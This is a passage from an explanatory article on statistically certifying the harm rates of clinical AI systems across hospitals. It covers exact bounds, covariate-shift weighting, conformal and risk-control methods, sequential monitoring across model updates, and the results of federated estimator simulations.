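The result is also a net figure. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, using the AI causes 20 injuries and prevents 30, so that injuries fall from 100 to 90. A perfect randomised trial would show 10 fewer injuries, but going by those two totals alone, the AI could have caused anywhere from 0 to 90. To find the 20, someone would have to review each injured patient's case and judge what would have happened without the AI.

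## From an estimate to a certificate

A certificate for a fracture-finding AI at hospital B might read like this. Between January and June, version 3 of the system read the X-rays of adults at hospital B. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these patients needed surgery within 30 days for a fracture the system had missed. This holds if the cases reviewers checked were a random sample and the reviewers found every such injury.

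Each detail limits what the certificate covers. A patient whose late diagnosis caused weeks of pain but no surgery doesn't count as harmed here. July's patients aren't covered unless we assume that nothing has changed since June. The 95% describes the procedure. If the assumptions hold, auditors who issue many such certificates will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

In *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) recommend displaying a similar list with every certificate, including the date of the last calibration and whether any privacy protection covers a single record or a whole person. They worry that readers will mistake a narrow measure for a broad one and be falsely reassured.

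### Why the usual interval fails for rare harm

The federated estimators described so far come with large-sample confidence intervals, which add and subtract a multiple of the standard error from the estimate. The theory Steingrimsson and colleagues give for a model's performance in a target population is also large-sample. The true coverage of such an interval approaches 95% as cases accumulate, but a hospital can't use the theory to work out how many cases are enough.

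Suppose reviewers find 2 harms in 1,000 cases. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% normal bound is 0.2% + 1.645 × 0.14%, or about 0.43%. The exact bound is about 0.63%, nearly half as high again. It is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, write as

$$\bar\theta(k;m,\delta)=\inf\{\theta: F(k;m,\theta)<\delta\},$$

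where $F(k;m,\theta)$ is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer harms in $m$ cases if the true rate is $\theta$. At a rate of 0.63%, 2 or fewer harms would turn up in only 5% of samples of 1,000.

The normal bound fails more often than it should. With 1,000 cases and a true harm rate of 0.5%, it falls below the true rate in about 12% of audits. At a true rate of 0.1%, it does so in 37% of audits, because that many contain no harm and the bound is then zero. The exact bound fails at most 5% of the time at any true rate and sample size, but it still requires independent cases that represent the target population.

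The calculation can account for some failures of the assumptions. If reviewers might miss up to a fifth of the injuries, dividing the exact bound by 0.8 keeps it valid and raises it from 0.63% to 0.79%.

### Certifying one hospital from another's records

If a hospital finds no harms, it needs about 3,000 checked cases of its own to certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. If hospital A's records have to stand in for hospital B's patients, the effective sample size from the two-hospital example suggests that 2.56 times as many cases are needed, or roughly 7,700.

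That figure is only a rule of thumb, and here it is too low. Suppose all the harm falls on patients aged 65 and over. They make up 70% of B's patients, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 at B means 1 in 700 among the older ones. A's 7,700 cases include only 1,540 older patients, so there is an 11% chance that none of them was harmed, in which case an auditor using the rule would wrongly certify B.

The largest weight is 3.5, so no kind of patient is more than 3.5 times as common at B as at A. If similar patients face the same risk of harm at both hospitals, B's harm rate can't be more than 3.5 times A's. To certify B below 1 in 1,000, it is therefore enough to certify A below 1 in 3,500, which takes about 10,500 cases without harm.

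Multiplying by the largest weight gives a loose limit when the records contain some errors or harms. Park and colleagues instead thin the source's data, keeping each case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and apply the exact bound to the cases that remain. Hospital A would keep all its older patients and a random 11% of its younger ones, leaving about 286 of 1,000 cases, with B's age mix. In the earlier example, about 18 of those 286 would be errors, which gives an upper limit of 9.2% for B's error rate, compared with 15% from multiplying A's own upper limit by 3.5. The true rate is 6.2%. The hospital has to draw the random sample once and accept the result, since redrawing until the bound looks good would invalidate it.

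Thinning suits a federated audit because hospital A can do it on its own computers and send back two counts, the cases kept and the harms among them. If ten hospitals like A each had 1,050 cases without harm, each would keep about 300 with B's age mix, and together they would supply the 3,000 that B needs.

The number of cases rises quickly as the assumptions weaken:

| What the certificate for B relies on | Cases without harm needed |
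|---|---|
| A random sample of B's own patients | 3,000 |
| A's patients, with known age shares and equal harm rates within each age group | 10,500 |
| The same, but reviewers may miss up to 20% of injuries | about 13,000 |
| The same again, but patients at B may be harmed up to twice as often as similar patients at A | about 26,000 |

All this assumes the weights are known. Hospital B can count its patients by age group, but with dozens of covariates someone has to estimate the weights from data. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that guarantees at a fixed sample size typically require the true weights, and that results with estimated weights are generally large-sample ones. The finite-sample bound in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also uses known, bounded weights, and extending it to estimated weights would require further control of the estimation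 error.

Park and colleagues partly solve this by putting a range around each weight and using the worst case within it. If B knows only that between 65% and 75% of its patients are older, the largest possible weight is 3.75 and the audit needs about 11,250 cases. The chance that the range is wrong adds to the certificate's 5% chance of error.

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, study sets of predicted outcomes meant to contain the true outcome with a guaranteed probability. They prove that if the difference between the two populations is completely unknown, a set with a guarantee at every sample size is nearly useless, because it must include almost any possible outcome most of the time. They provide a large-sample guarantee instead.

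Their proof is about prediction sets, but harm rates probably have the same problem. If 0.5% of B's patients are of a kind that A almost never sees, A's records could show no harm even if the AI harms all of those patients. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as a cap on the weights.

For a certificate, a few broad groups with known shares may work better than many covariates with estimated weights. But this approach assumes that patients within each group have the same harm rate at both hospitals, which is less plausible for "everyone over 65" than for patients who match on thirty features.

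### Multi-source conformal inference

Larry Han, who developed the multiply robust federated estimator with Shen and Zubizarreta, also worked on a federated method described in terms of guarantees. *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2024) presents this method, which constructs prediction intervals for target-site patients whose outcomes are missing. Conformal inference uses the size of a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction.

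Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The method estimates a cut-off $r$ such that, for 90% of the target's patients with missing outcomes, the actual stay would be within $r$ days of the prediction. Each site estimates this cut-off for the target using a density ratio and an outcome model, much as the estimator for average effects does. A penalized regression like the one described earlier then combines the sites' cut-offs.

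Theorem 2.6 covers the case where patients with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes at every site. It also assumes that whether an outcome is missing depends only on the site and the covariates, and that every kind of patient has some chance of a recorded outcome. Given the data used to find the cut-off, the probability that the interval contains a missing outcome at the target is

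$$(1-\alpha)+O_P(n^{-1/2}+R_n),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage. The term $R_n$ is a product of errors in the nuisance functions.

Theorem 2.9 allows some sites to have different outcomes, provided they get no weight. It describes an ideal weighting that uses only the target and suitable sources, and the penalty is meant to approach that weighting as data accumulate. Its error term is harder to keep small because, besides products of errors, it includes the difference between the fitted outcome models of each source and the target, with no small factor multiplying that difference. A poor model at either site therefore affects the coverage directly.

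Liu and colleagues applied the method to the Norwood procedure, an operation on children born with severe heart defects. They had records of 3,457 operations in the United States from 2016 to 2022, about a fifth of which were missing the length of stay. They used four regions as the sites. For one child in the Midwest, the method gave a 50% interval of 24.3 to 39.9 days. For a child in the South, the 80% interval was over 30 days shorter than one based on the South's records alone. Pooling all the regions gave similar results, which suggests that the regions didn't differ much. Since the missing stays are unknown, we can't tell from this application how many of them the intervals contained.

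These intervals are useful to a family planning for a long stay, but covering individual outcomes does not bound a harm rate. For a yes-or-no injury, the method would predict "no injury", "injury" or "could be either". Predicting "no injury" for everyone would meet a 95% coverage target whether the harm rate was 0.4% or 4%, because it would be right 99.6% or 96% of the time.

Raising the target to 99.9% would make the two questions nearly the same, because predicting "no injury" for everyone reaches that coverage only if the harm rate is at most 0.1%. But the theorem's coverage is only approximate, with an error term in $n^{-1/2}$, which is about 3 percentage points at 1,000 records. The theorem doesn't give the constant multiplying $n^{-1/2}$, which would have to be tiny for the result to be useful at 0.1%.

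### Risk control

Distribution-free risk control comes much closer to a certificate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, summarise its aim as choosing a setting $\psi$ of a system so that

$$P\{\mathcal R(\psi)\le\epsilon\}\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal R(\psi)$ is the average loss at that setting. If the loss is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, $\mathcal R$ is the harm rate, $\epsilon$ is the certified bound and $1-\delta$ is its probability. "Distribution-free" means that the method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, though the checked cases still have to represent the later ones.

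Suppose an AI clears X-rays as normal, without a radiologist, whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cleared X-rays and fewer missed fractures. The hospital could start at the highest threshold and work down, computing the exact bound on missed fractures at each one, and choose the last threshold before the bound reaches 1 in 1,000. A result in Park and colleagues' paper implies that the bound needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because the risk only falls as the threshold rises.

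If the settings have no such order, the hospital must split the 5% among them. With 20 candidate settings, each gets 0.25%, and certifying one takes about 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. A hospital that can't change the settings has only one candidate, and risk control reduces to the exact bound.

Standard conformal methods have similar names but give a weaker guarantee. They control the error only on average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that with 500 calibration cases and a target of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the resulting error rate exceeds the target. A certificate needs the stronger guarantee that the bound holds with high probability for the sample the hospital drew.

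### Checking more than once

A hospital that keeps its AI running will want to update the certificate as cases come in. The exact bound doesn't allow for this, because its 5% error rate applies to one check at a sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor recalculates the bound after every case and certifies the system as soon as it falls to 1 in 1,000, the error rate can be much higher. When the true harm rate is just over 1 in 1,000, the chance of wrongly certifying the system within 9,200 cases is about 12%, and it keeps growing as the checks continue.

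Confidence sequences solve this problem. They are bounds that hold at every sample size *simultaneously* with the stated probability, so the auditor can look at any time and stop at will. Many of them rest on a betting argument, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) traces to a result called Ville's inequality. An auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each case that no harm will follow. After a case with outcome $z$ (1 for harm, 0 for none), the money changes by the factor

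$$1+\lambda(\epsilon-z),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rate to certify and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is $\epsilon$ or higher, the money can't grow on average, and Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 units at no more than 1 in 20. Once it does, the auditor can certify a rate below $\epsilon$ with 95% confidence.

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, an auditor who bets everything each time reaches 20 units after about 3,000 clean cases, the same number the one-time bound requires. But a single injury loses all the money, leaving nothing to bet with. An auditor who bets half each time needs about 6,000 clean cases. An injury then loses half the money, and winning it back takes about 1,400 more clean cases. With one injury, this auditor can certify after about 7,400 cases, compared with 4,700 for a single planned check.

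Hultberg and colleagues give a formula with the same kind of guarantee for systems with an adjustable threshold, and extend it to known weights. Certifying a rate of 1 in 1,000 with it takes at least about 7,200 clean cases. They also prove that the formula's safety margin shrinks about as fast as possible in large samples.

With a fixed bet, the auditor's money depends only on how many cases were clean and how many involved an injury. Hospitals could therefore run the scheme together by sending a coordinator their running totals. They could then certify the average rate over all the cases they checked.

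### A federated certificate

Akter and colleagues have built the most complete method of this kind, Fed-SRC. For a stated mix of sites, it certifies the error rate among the outputs a system is confident enough to release, and it allows repeated checks. They designed it for chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents. Each site sends counts of outputs and errors in each band of confidence scores, with random noise added to protect privacy. The coordinator's bound includes separate margins for sampling error, the noise, and any difference between the mix of sites that supplied the cases and the mix where the system will be used.

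Fed-SRC's bounds held in every trial. With the same privacy noise, the bounds of certificates that don't account for it failed in 146 to 198 of 200 trials, depending on the method. But Fed-SRC often couldn't certify anything, and it never certified the main target, a 10% error rate. On one set of questions, it certified a 20% error rate in all 200 trials without privacy noise, using about 19,000 draws on average from only 480 distinct answers. The experiment could reuse each answer about 40 times, but a hospital with 480 patients can't count them as 19,000.

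Rare harm would be much harder still to certify. Even with one confidence band, no privacy noise and 10,000 clean cases, the simpler version of their formula can't certify a rate below about 2.9%. The exact bound for a single check is about 0.03%. The gap is mainly because the formula allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, while outcomes vary very little when harm is rare. The betting scheme makes use of this low variation. Akter and colleagues suggest betting methods as a possible improvement.

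The formula also adds a margin when the mix of sites differs from the target population's. If two hospitals each supply half the cases but the target population is 60% from one and 40% from the other, the margin is 10 percentage points. To certify a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospitals would have to match the target's mix almost perfectly or reweight their results to it.

### When the vendor updates the model

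A certificate is based on cases that one version of the system handled. An update may fix old mistakes and introduce new ones, and the old cases contain no information about the new mistakes. An update that improves the system on average could still raise the harm rate at one hospital.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured the effect of replacing the language model in a system that returns a set of possible answers to multiple-choice questions. They set a threshold so that the set would omit the right answer at most 10% of the time. When they switched to a smaller model and kept the old threshold, the set omitted the right answer 16.4% of the time. Setting a new threshold on fresh data reduced this to 9.9%.

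Each separately certified version adds to the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Dubey and Huo calculate that this chance reaches 99.4% with 100 independent certificates at 95% confidence, so they divide a total 5% chance of error among all the certificates. A vendor that expects 20 versions could allow 0.25% for each, which doubles the clean cases needed per version from 3,000 to 6,000.

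If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the shares can shrink over time, with the $r$-th attempt getting $6\delta/(\pi^2r^2)$ of a total budget $\delta$. To certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, the first version would need about 3,500 clean cases and the tenth about 8,100. Failed attempts also have to use up part of the budget, because otherwise a vendor could keep drawing new samples until one happened to look good. The vendor has to choose the version before drawing the cases that will certify it.

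Between updates, Dubey and Huo have the auditor bet the other way, that harms exceed the certified rate, and a large gain sets off an alarm. If the certificates and the alarm are each allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the alarm goes off when the auditor's balance reaches 40 units, and the chance of any false certificate or false alarm over the whole deployment is at most 5%. The balance carries over from one update to the next. In their simulations, this detected persistent problems that were missed when the balance was reset for each version.

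Such an alarm is slow for rare harms. Suppose the certified rate is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate rises to 3 in 1,000. With a well-chosen bet, the alarm would typically take about 2,800 checked cases, including eight or nine injuries. It takes even longer after a long safe period, because the auditor loses most of the money during that time. Dubey and Huo reduce this extra delay by spreading the money over bets that start at different times.

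Another approach, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, compares the average loss since deployment with the loss before it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both build on this approach. A running average can hide a sudden change. If 10,000 cases at a harm rate of 0.1% precede 1,000 cases at 0.5%, the average is only about 0.14%. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk has stayed under the limit at every step, and assume almost nothing about how the data might change. They limit the false alarm rate, show that the test is consistent in the long run and, under some conditions, bound the time it takes to detect a violation. Even so, the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the system is safe, since there may have been too few cases to detect a violation.

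Hospitals may not know about an update. In Dubey and Huo's experiments, sites compared digital fingerprints of their software with those of the certified version. After an uncertified change, this check cut from 29.8% to 0.4% the share of questions that the system answered with a miss rate above its certified limit. The check would take hospitals little effort and needs no patient data.

### When the average hides a bad hospital

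Suppose ten hospitals with equal numbers of patients use the same AI. The harm rate is 0.05% at nine of them and 0.5% at the tenth. The average is 0.095%, so a certificate that the average is below 0.1% would be correct, even though the tenth hospital's rate is five times that threshold.

In *When Average Calibration Fails*, Shahid (2026) found this pattern in brain scans from 20 institutions. The goal was to outline tumours while missing at most 10% of the tumour on average. A single threshold based on all the institutions' scans met that goal overall, but the average miss exceeded 10% at eight institutions and reached 17.8% at the worst. Even a large institution with 382 patients, 30% of the total, had an average miss of 15.0%.

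Setting each threshold locally reduced the failures to between one and two institutions on average, but the marked regions averaged 83 times the size of the real tumours. Small institutions had so few scans that the method could keep them within the limit only by marking enormous regions as possible tumour. Shahid's compromise, which blends each institution's results with everyone's, left about three institutions over the limit, with regions about twice the tumours' size. These blended thresholds have no formal guarantee, so they would not support a certificate for any one hospital.

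Separate certificates for each hospital avoid the problem but need far more data. If all ten bounds are to hold at once with 95% confidence, each can have a 0.5% chance of error. Each hospital then needs about 5,300 clean cases to certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, or about 53,000 in total, compared with 3,000 to certify the average rate.

Those separate bounds would be more useful, however. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) points out that coverage within every group ensures coverage in any mixture of the groups. Likewise, if the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 at every hospital, it is below 1 in 1,000 for any combination of their patients. A certificate for the average, by contrast, fails if more patients start going to the tenth hospital.

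Subgroups within hospitals raise the same issue. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) extends federated conformal prediction to groups that may overlap, such as patients over 65 and patients with implants. The method divides patients into non-overlapping cells, four in this example, and each site sends a compressed summary of its scores for each cell. The prediction sets have approximately the intended coverage in every listed group, with an error that depends on how much the summaries compress the scores. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) presents a related method that aims for valid coverage in one site's own population but handles only covariate shift.

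Both methods concern individual predictions, so a harm-rate certificate would still need an exact bound for each group. Wen and colleagues' guarantee also covers only groups that someone named beforehand. If nobody listed patients with a rare bone disease as a group, the AI could harm them even though every certificate was correct.

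## What simulations and controlled experiments found

Simulations can show how these estimators perform with limited data, because researchers who generate the data know the true value and can count how often an interval contains it.

Han and colleagues tested MR_L1, their multiply robust estimator, on simulated data from five sites. The target site had 300 patients, and the four source sites had 500, 500, 1,000 and 1,000. Each patient had four covariates, which followed a normal distribution at the target and skewed normal distributions at the sources. The outcome was continuous, and the treatment made no difference for any patient, so the true treatment effect was zero. They ran the simulation 500 times.

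The simulations compared MR_L1 with the target's own doubly robust estimate and with three ways of combining all the sites: weighting by sample size, weighting by inverse variance, and the penalized regression. Those three used the same set of models at every site. MR_L1 also used the penalized regression, but allowed a choice between two candidates for each outcome model and propensity score.

In the table, "wrong" means the common models were wrong at all four sources, and "right" means they were right at all four. RMSE is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Coverage is the share of runs in which the 95% interval contained the truth.

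| Estimator | RMSE (wrong) | Coverage (wrong) | Interval length (wrong) | RMSE (right) | Coverage (right) | Interval length (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 0.141 | 95.0% | 0.551 | 0.141 | 95.0% | 0.551 |
| Sample-size weights | 1.987 | 99.8% | 7.035 | 0.045 | 96.8% | 0.195 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.219 | 82.6% | 0.567 | 0.044 | 95.6% | 0.191 |
| Penalized regression, common models | 0.144 | 93.6% | 0.547 | 0.064 | 95.8% | 0.260 |
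| MR_L1 | 0.061 | 96.0% | 0.234 | 0.063 | 96.0% | 0.253 |

When the common models were wrong, MR_L1 cut the RMSE from 0.141 to 0.061. The target would have needed about 1,600 patients of its own to do as well. Inverse-variance weighting covered the truth in only 82.6% of runs. Sample-size weighting covered it in 99.8%, but only because its intervals were about 13 times as long as the target's own. (With 500 runs, an interval whose true coverage is 95% will usually show between 93% and 97%, so the other differences in coverage mean little.)

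When the common models were right, inverse-variance weighting was best. Its RMSE of 0.044 is what about 3,100 target patients would give, nearly all of the 3,300 in the simulation. MR_L1 did only as well as an estimate from 1,500 target patients would. The penalized regression with common models had almost the same RMSE as MR_L1, so MR_L1's higher RMSE seems to come from the penalty that guards against unsuitable sites.

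Han and colleagues also made the common models wrong at two of the four sources. MR_L1 again had an RMSE of about 0.06. The penalized regression with common models had an RMSE of 0.140, no real improvement on using the target alone, even though two sources with 1,500 patients between them had the right models. Inverse-variance weighting did about the same, at 0.139. The penalized regression's result is a bit surprising, since the method is supposed to keep the good sources, but Han and colleagues don't comment on it.

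### What made the test easy

MR_L1 did well in the "wrong" setting because its second candidate used the same transformed covariates that Han and colleagues had used to generate the data, so at every source one of its candidates was correct. The target's models were also correct throughout. The simulation therefore confirms that the method can pick out a correct model from two candidates, but it doesn't test what happens when neither is correct.

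Estimating a treatment effect rather than an error rate also helped. According to the published formulas, the average outcome is 210 at the target but nearly 6,000 at any source whose outcomes depend on the transformed covariates. The treatment has no effect at either site, so such a source can still help estimate the treatment effect, but it would be useless for estimating an error rate. In the "wrong" setting, all four sources are of this kind, so an error-rate version of the same test could at best have matched the target's own estimate.

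The outcome was also very predictable. If half of the target's 300 patients received the treatment at random, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a standard error of about 4. The target's adjusted estimate had an RMSE of 0.141, so the covariates must explain nearly all the variation in the outcome. Rare harm is much harder to predict. Suppose a fifth of patients each face a 1 in 200 risk of harm and the rest face none, for an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that gave each patient's risk correctly would explain only 0.4% of the variation in who is harmed.

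### Covariate mismatch

In a further simulation, the sources recorded all four covariates and the target only two. Estimates that used only the two shared covariates were badly biased at every source. The penalized regression gave nearly all the weight to the target, so its RMSE was 0.134, barely below the 0.136 from the target alone. MR_L1 used all four covariates at the sources and had an RMSE of 0.067. Its intervals contained the true value in 94.4% of runs and were about half as long as those from the target alone. Intervals from inverse-variance weighting contained the true value in 88.2% of runs.

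This is decent evidence that the second regression works. But Han and colleagues generated the target's outcomes from the two shared covariates alone, so the target wasn't missing any covariate that affected them. The simulation doesn't cover the harder problem in the earlier example of metal implants.

### Wrong models everywhere, and many hospitals

In *Privacy-Preserving, Communication-Efficient, and Target-Flexible Hospital Quality Measurement*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) simulated a continuous outcome with wrong outcome and propensity models at every hospital, including the target. The target had 100 patients, the sources averaged about 200, and the number of hospitals was 10, 20 or 50. With wrong models everywhere, the penalized regression's confidence intervals contained the true value in 96.7% of 1,000 runs with 10 hospitals and 92.9% with 50.

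That result is better than one might expect, but the models were only slightly wrong. They left out some squared terms, which biased the target's own estimate by 0.10, compared with its RMSE of 0.74. A model that missed the main cause of an AI system's errors could make the estimates much worse.

I find a result from the same paper with *correct* models more worrying.

The authors tried a variant of the penalized regression that penalizes the squared weights, so it shrinks the weights of unsuitable hospitals without dropping those hospitals.

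| Hospitals | Bias | Average interval length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 98.8% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.23 | 96.3% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 84.4% |

Adding hospitals shortened the interval but did not reduce the bias, so the interval missed the true value more often. RMSE still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, and someone who looked only at RMSE would have concluded that more hospitals were better. The problem was milder for the standard penalized regression, whose bias rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and whose coverage fell from 97.3% to 94.6%.

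The 84.4% coverage is worse for a certificate than it appears, because nearly all the misses are on the same side. If a bias of this relative size made a harm rate look too low, a one-sided 95% upper limit would fall below the true rate in roughly a fifth of audits.

Ignoring the differences between hospitals' patients gave much worse results. Weighting hospitals by sample size, without density ratios, produced confidence intervals that contained the true value in 24.9% of runs with 10 hospitals and in none of the 1,000 runs with 50.

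### Unsuitable sources

In the FACE paper, Han and colleagues varied the number of unsuitable sources and how unsuitable they were. They simulated ten sites with 200 patients each and a true effect of 3.0 at the target. The scenarios ranged from all nine sources having the same effect as the target to all nine having an effect of 5.0. The outcome and propensity models were correct, but the density ratios were wrong. FACE's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. Its RMSE stayed below that of an estimate from the target's data alone, though the advantage shrank as the sources got worse. Sample-size and inverse-variance weighting had large biases and poor coverage once several sources were unsuitable.

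*Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* tested its site-selection method, PFWS, on risk ratios, with 1,000 patients spread over one target site and two source sites. When both sources were suitable, PFWS did about as well as an estimator that used every site, while weighting without selection barely improved on using the target's data alone. When neither was suitable, PFWS gave nearly the same results as using the target's data alone. *A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025) also reports that a selection step identified and excluded the unsuitable sources when half of the sources were unsuitable.

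These tests mostly involve sources that are easy to reject. In the PFWS simulation, an unsuitable source's risk ratio was 5 higher than the target's, so a treatment that doubled the risk at the target hospital would multiply it by seven at the source. Sources with a smaller bias, like hospital C in the earlier example, are harder to reject. The FACE simulations include small biases of 0.2 and 0.4, but only in one or two of the nine sources, where they have little effect on the results.

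### Poor overlap, yes-or-no outcomes and small sites

*Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (2025) simulated times until an event, including a setting with poor overlap between treated and untreated patients. There, borrowing from other regions cut the RMSE by up to about 67% compared with using the target alone, but coverage sometimes fell below 95%. Borrowing is therefore probably the better choice in this setting for an analyst who wants the best single estimate, but there is more reason to hesitate when the goal is to certify a harm rate. Larger source samples helped only modestly, because the method ties its estimate to the target's own data.

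Yes-or-no outcomes are closer to AI errors and harms. *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* (2026) simulated them in five small trials that shared only summaries. Its intervals contained the true value in 91.7% to 95.2% of runs, depending on the scenario. Two methods that used individual records reached 92.9% to 96.1%, so using only summaries reduced coverage slightly. Ordinary meta-analysis reached only 47.4% to 89.1%. The simulated outcomes can't have been very rare, though, because the published variances for the single-trial version imply that estimates typically varied by 5 to 7 percentage points from run to run. Variation that large would obscure a harm rate of 0.1%.

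*Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (2026) tested sites with as few as 30 records alongside sites with 100 and 1,000, again with a continuous outcome. In one simulation, a site had the wrong model for its missing data, and borrowing the right model from another site corrected the mistake. For an AI audit, this suggests that hospitals should share their candidate models as well as their results, though this only helps if at least one hospital has a good model.

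Patients who use more than one hospital can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Jang, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving causal mediation analysis using distributed electronic health record networks*, simulated 5 to 20 sites with 50 to 1,000 patients each. When every patient belonged to one site, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. They then let 10% to 30% of patients appear at several sites without linking the records. The estimates stayed right on average, but the intervals contained the true value less often as the overlap grew. This could easily matter in practice, since 35% of the patients in the Indiana network they studied had records at more than one hospital.

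The exact bound has the same weakness. If 3,000 records without harm belong to only 2,400 patients, and the harm rate is measured per patient, the upper limit is about 1.25 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Hospitals that can't link records would have to assume a maximum amount of duplication.

### Averaging the sites' results

Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, ran experiments with trained AI models and real datasets. They split each dataset among four participants and compared two ways of measuring a model's performance. The first calculates a metric for each participant and averages the results, weighted by the number of cases. The second calculates the metric once on all the cases together.

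Accuracy came out the same both ways, and so would an error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, but other metrics differed. Weighted precision was off by up to 0.39 on an image dataset and 0.19 on a tabular dataset. Precision is the share of cases assigned to a category that belong there, and the weighted version averages this over the categories. For solar power forecasts, R², the share of variation the model explains, was off by up to 0.26. The discrepancies were larger when the sites' results differed more from each other.

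This happens because the average weights hospitals by their number of patients, while sensitivity is calculated over the number of fractures. For example, two hospitals might each have 1,000 patients. The AI finds 9 of 10 fractures at one (90% sensitivity) and 45 of 90 at the other (50%). Averaging by number of patients gives 70%, but the AI found 54 of the 100 fractures, so its overall sensitivity is 54%. An error rate averages correctly because its denominator is the number of patients.

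Stricker and colleagues address this by having sites share quantities that can be summed. Each hospital sends its number of fractures and the number the AI found, and the coordinator adds up each across hospitals, then divides total found by total fractures. The same approach works for more complicated metrics. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, needs each category's count of true positives and its combined count of false positives and false negatives. R² needs two sums of squares, one of which uses the average outcome across all sites, so the sites must compute that average first. In the experiments, the results matched those from pooled data.

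Sharing counts also helps with certificates, because the coordinator can compute an exact bound from 54 successes in 100 but not from an average of percentages. A hospital that had no fractures can still be included, because it reports counts of zero even though its sensitivity is undefined. But the method doesn't adjust for differences between hospitals' patients.

### Testing at realistic harm rates

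None of these simulations tests a harm rate near 1 in 1,000, and none of the experiments involves a clinical AI system. Stricker and colleagues' models classified images and tabular data and forecast solar power, and the study measured whether their outputs were correct rather than whether they harmed anyone.

A simple calculation shows that the existing designs would struggle with rare harm. If 0.1% of patients were harmed at the five sites in the MR_L1 simulation, the target site would have no harmed patients in most runs, leaving nothing to compare the sources with. All five sites together would average 3.3 harmed patients per run. Even if the sites were identical, so that no models or weights were needed, the usual one-sided 95% normal upper limit would fall below the true rate in about 16% of runs.

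A more informative simulation would set the harm rate at about 0.1%, give several sources a modest bias in the same direction, and leave the correct model off the list of candidates. It should also report how often the upper limit falls below the true rate. The coverage figures above are all for two-sided intervals, which can hide this failure. If a 95% interval misses in 5% of runs and every miss is too low, its upper limit falls below the true rate in 5% of runs instead of the intended 2.5%.

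## What studies of real patient records found

With real records, nobody knows the true treatment effect, so researchers can't count how often their intervals contain it. Most report how much narrower the intervals became when they used information from other sites. For example, Li and Duan illustrated their estimator's efficiency gain by comparing insulin with other treatments for type 2 diabetes, with heart failure as the outcome.

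Three other applications come closer to a joint measurement of harm.

| | Heart attacks | COVID-19 vaccines | Hip fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 51 hospitals | 5 regions of the US Department of Veterans Affairs | 8 yearly groups of patients |
| Patients | 11,103 | 608,359 | 1,830 |
| Comparison | Artery procedure or drugs | Pfizer or Moderna | Fixing the bone or replacing the joint |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days, length of stay | Infection, and death with infection, within 120 or 180 days | Death or fewer than 10 days at home within a year |
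| Where the records were | One Medicare dataset | One health system | Two research teams |

### Heart attacks at 51 hospitals

Han and colleagues also studied heart-attack patients in the paper that reports their simulations with up to 50 hospitals. They compared percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a procedure that restores blood flow to the heart, with medical management, which relies on drugs and observation. They used a 20% sample of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had heart attacks between January 2014 and November 2017. The study included only hospitals with at least 80 PCI patients in the sample, so all 51 were fairly busy heart centres.

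Even so, each hospital had few deaths to analyze. The published rates imply that 285 of the 5,004 PCI patients (5.7%) and 807 of the 6,099 others (13.2%) died within 30 days. Hospitals therefore averaged fewer than six deaths each among PCI patients.

Each hospital was the target in turn, with the other 50 as sources. Han and colleagues adjusted for ten covariates, including age, the type of heart attack and a history of dementia or kidney failure. Patients differed a good deal between hospitals, with kidney failure affecting a fifth of patients at some and half at others. The analysis combined the hospitals' estimates with the penalized regression described earlier.

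After weighting, one rural hospital's own records had effective sample sizes of 67 PCI patients and 47 others. At the average death rates, a difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, so the hospital could not reliably detect even the raw gap of 7.5 points. Using records from all 51 hospitals raised the effective sample sizes to 1,345 and 1,266, which would lower the standard error to about 1.1 points.

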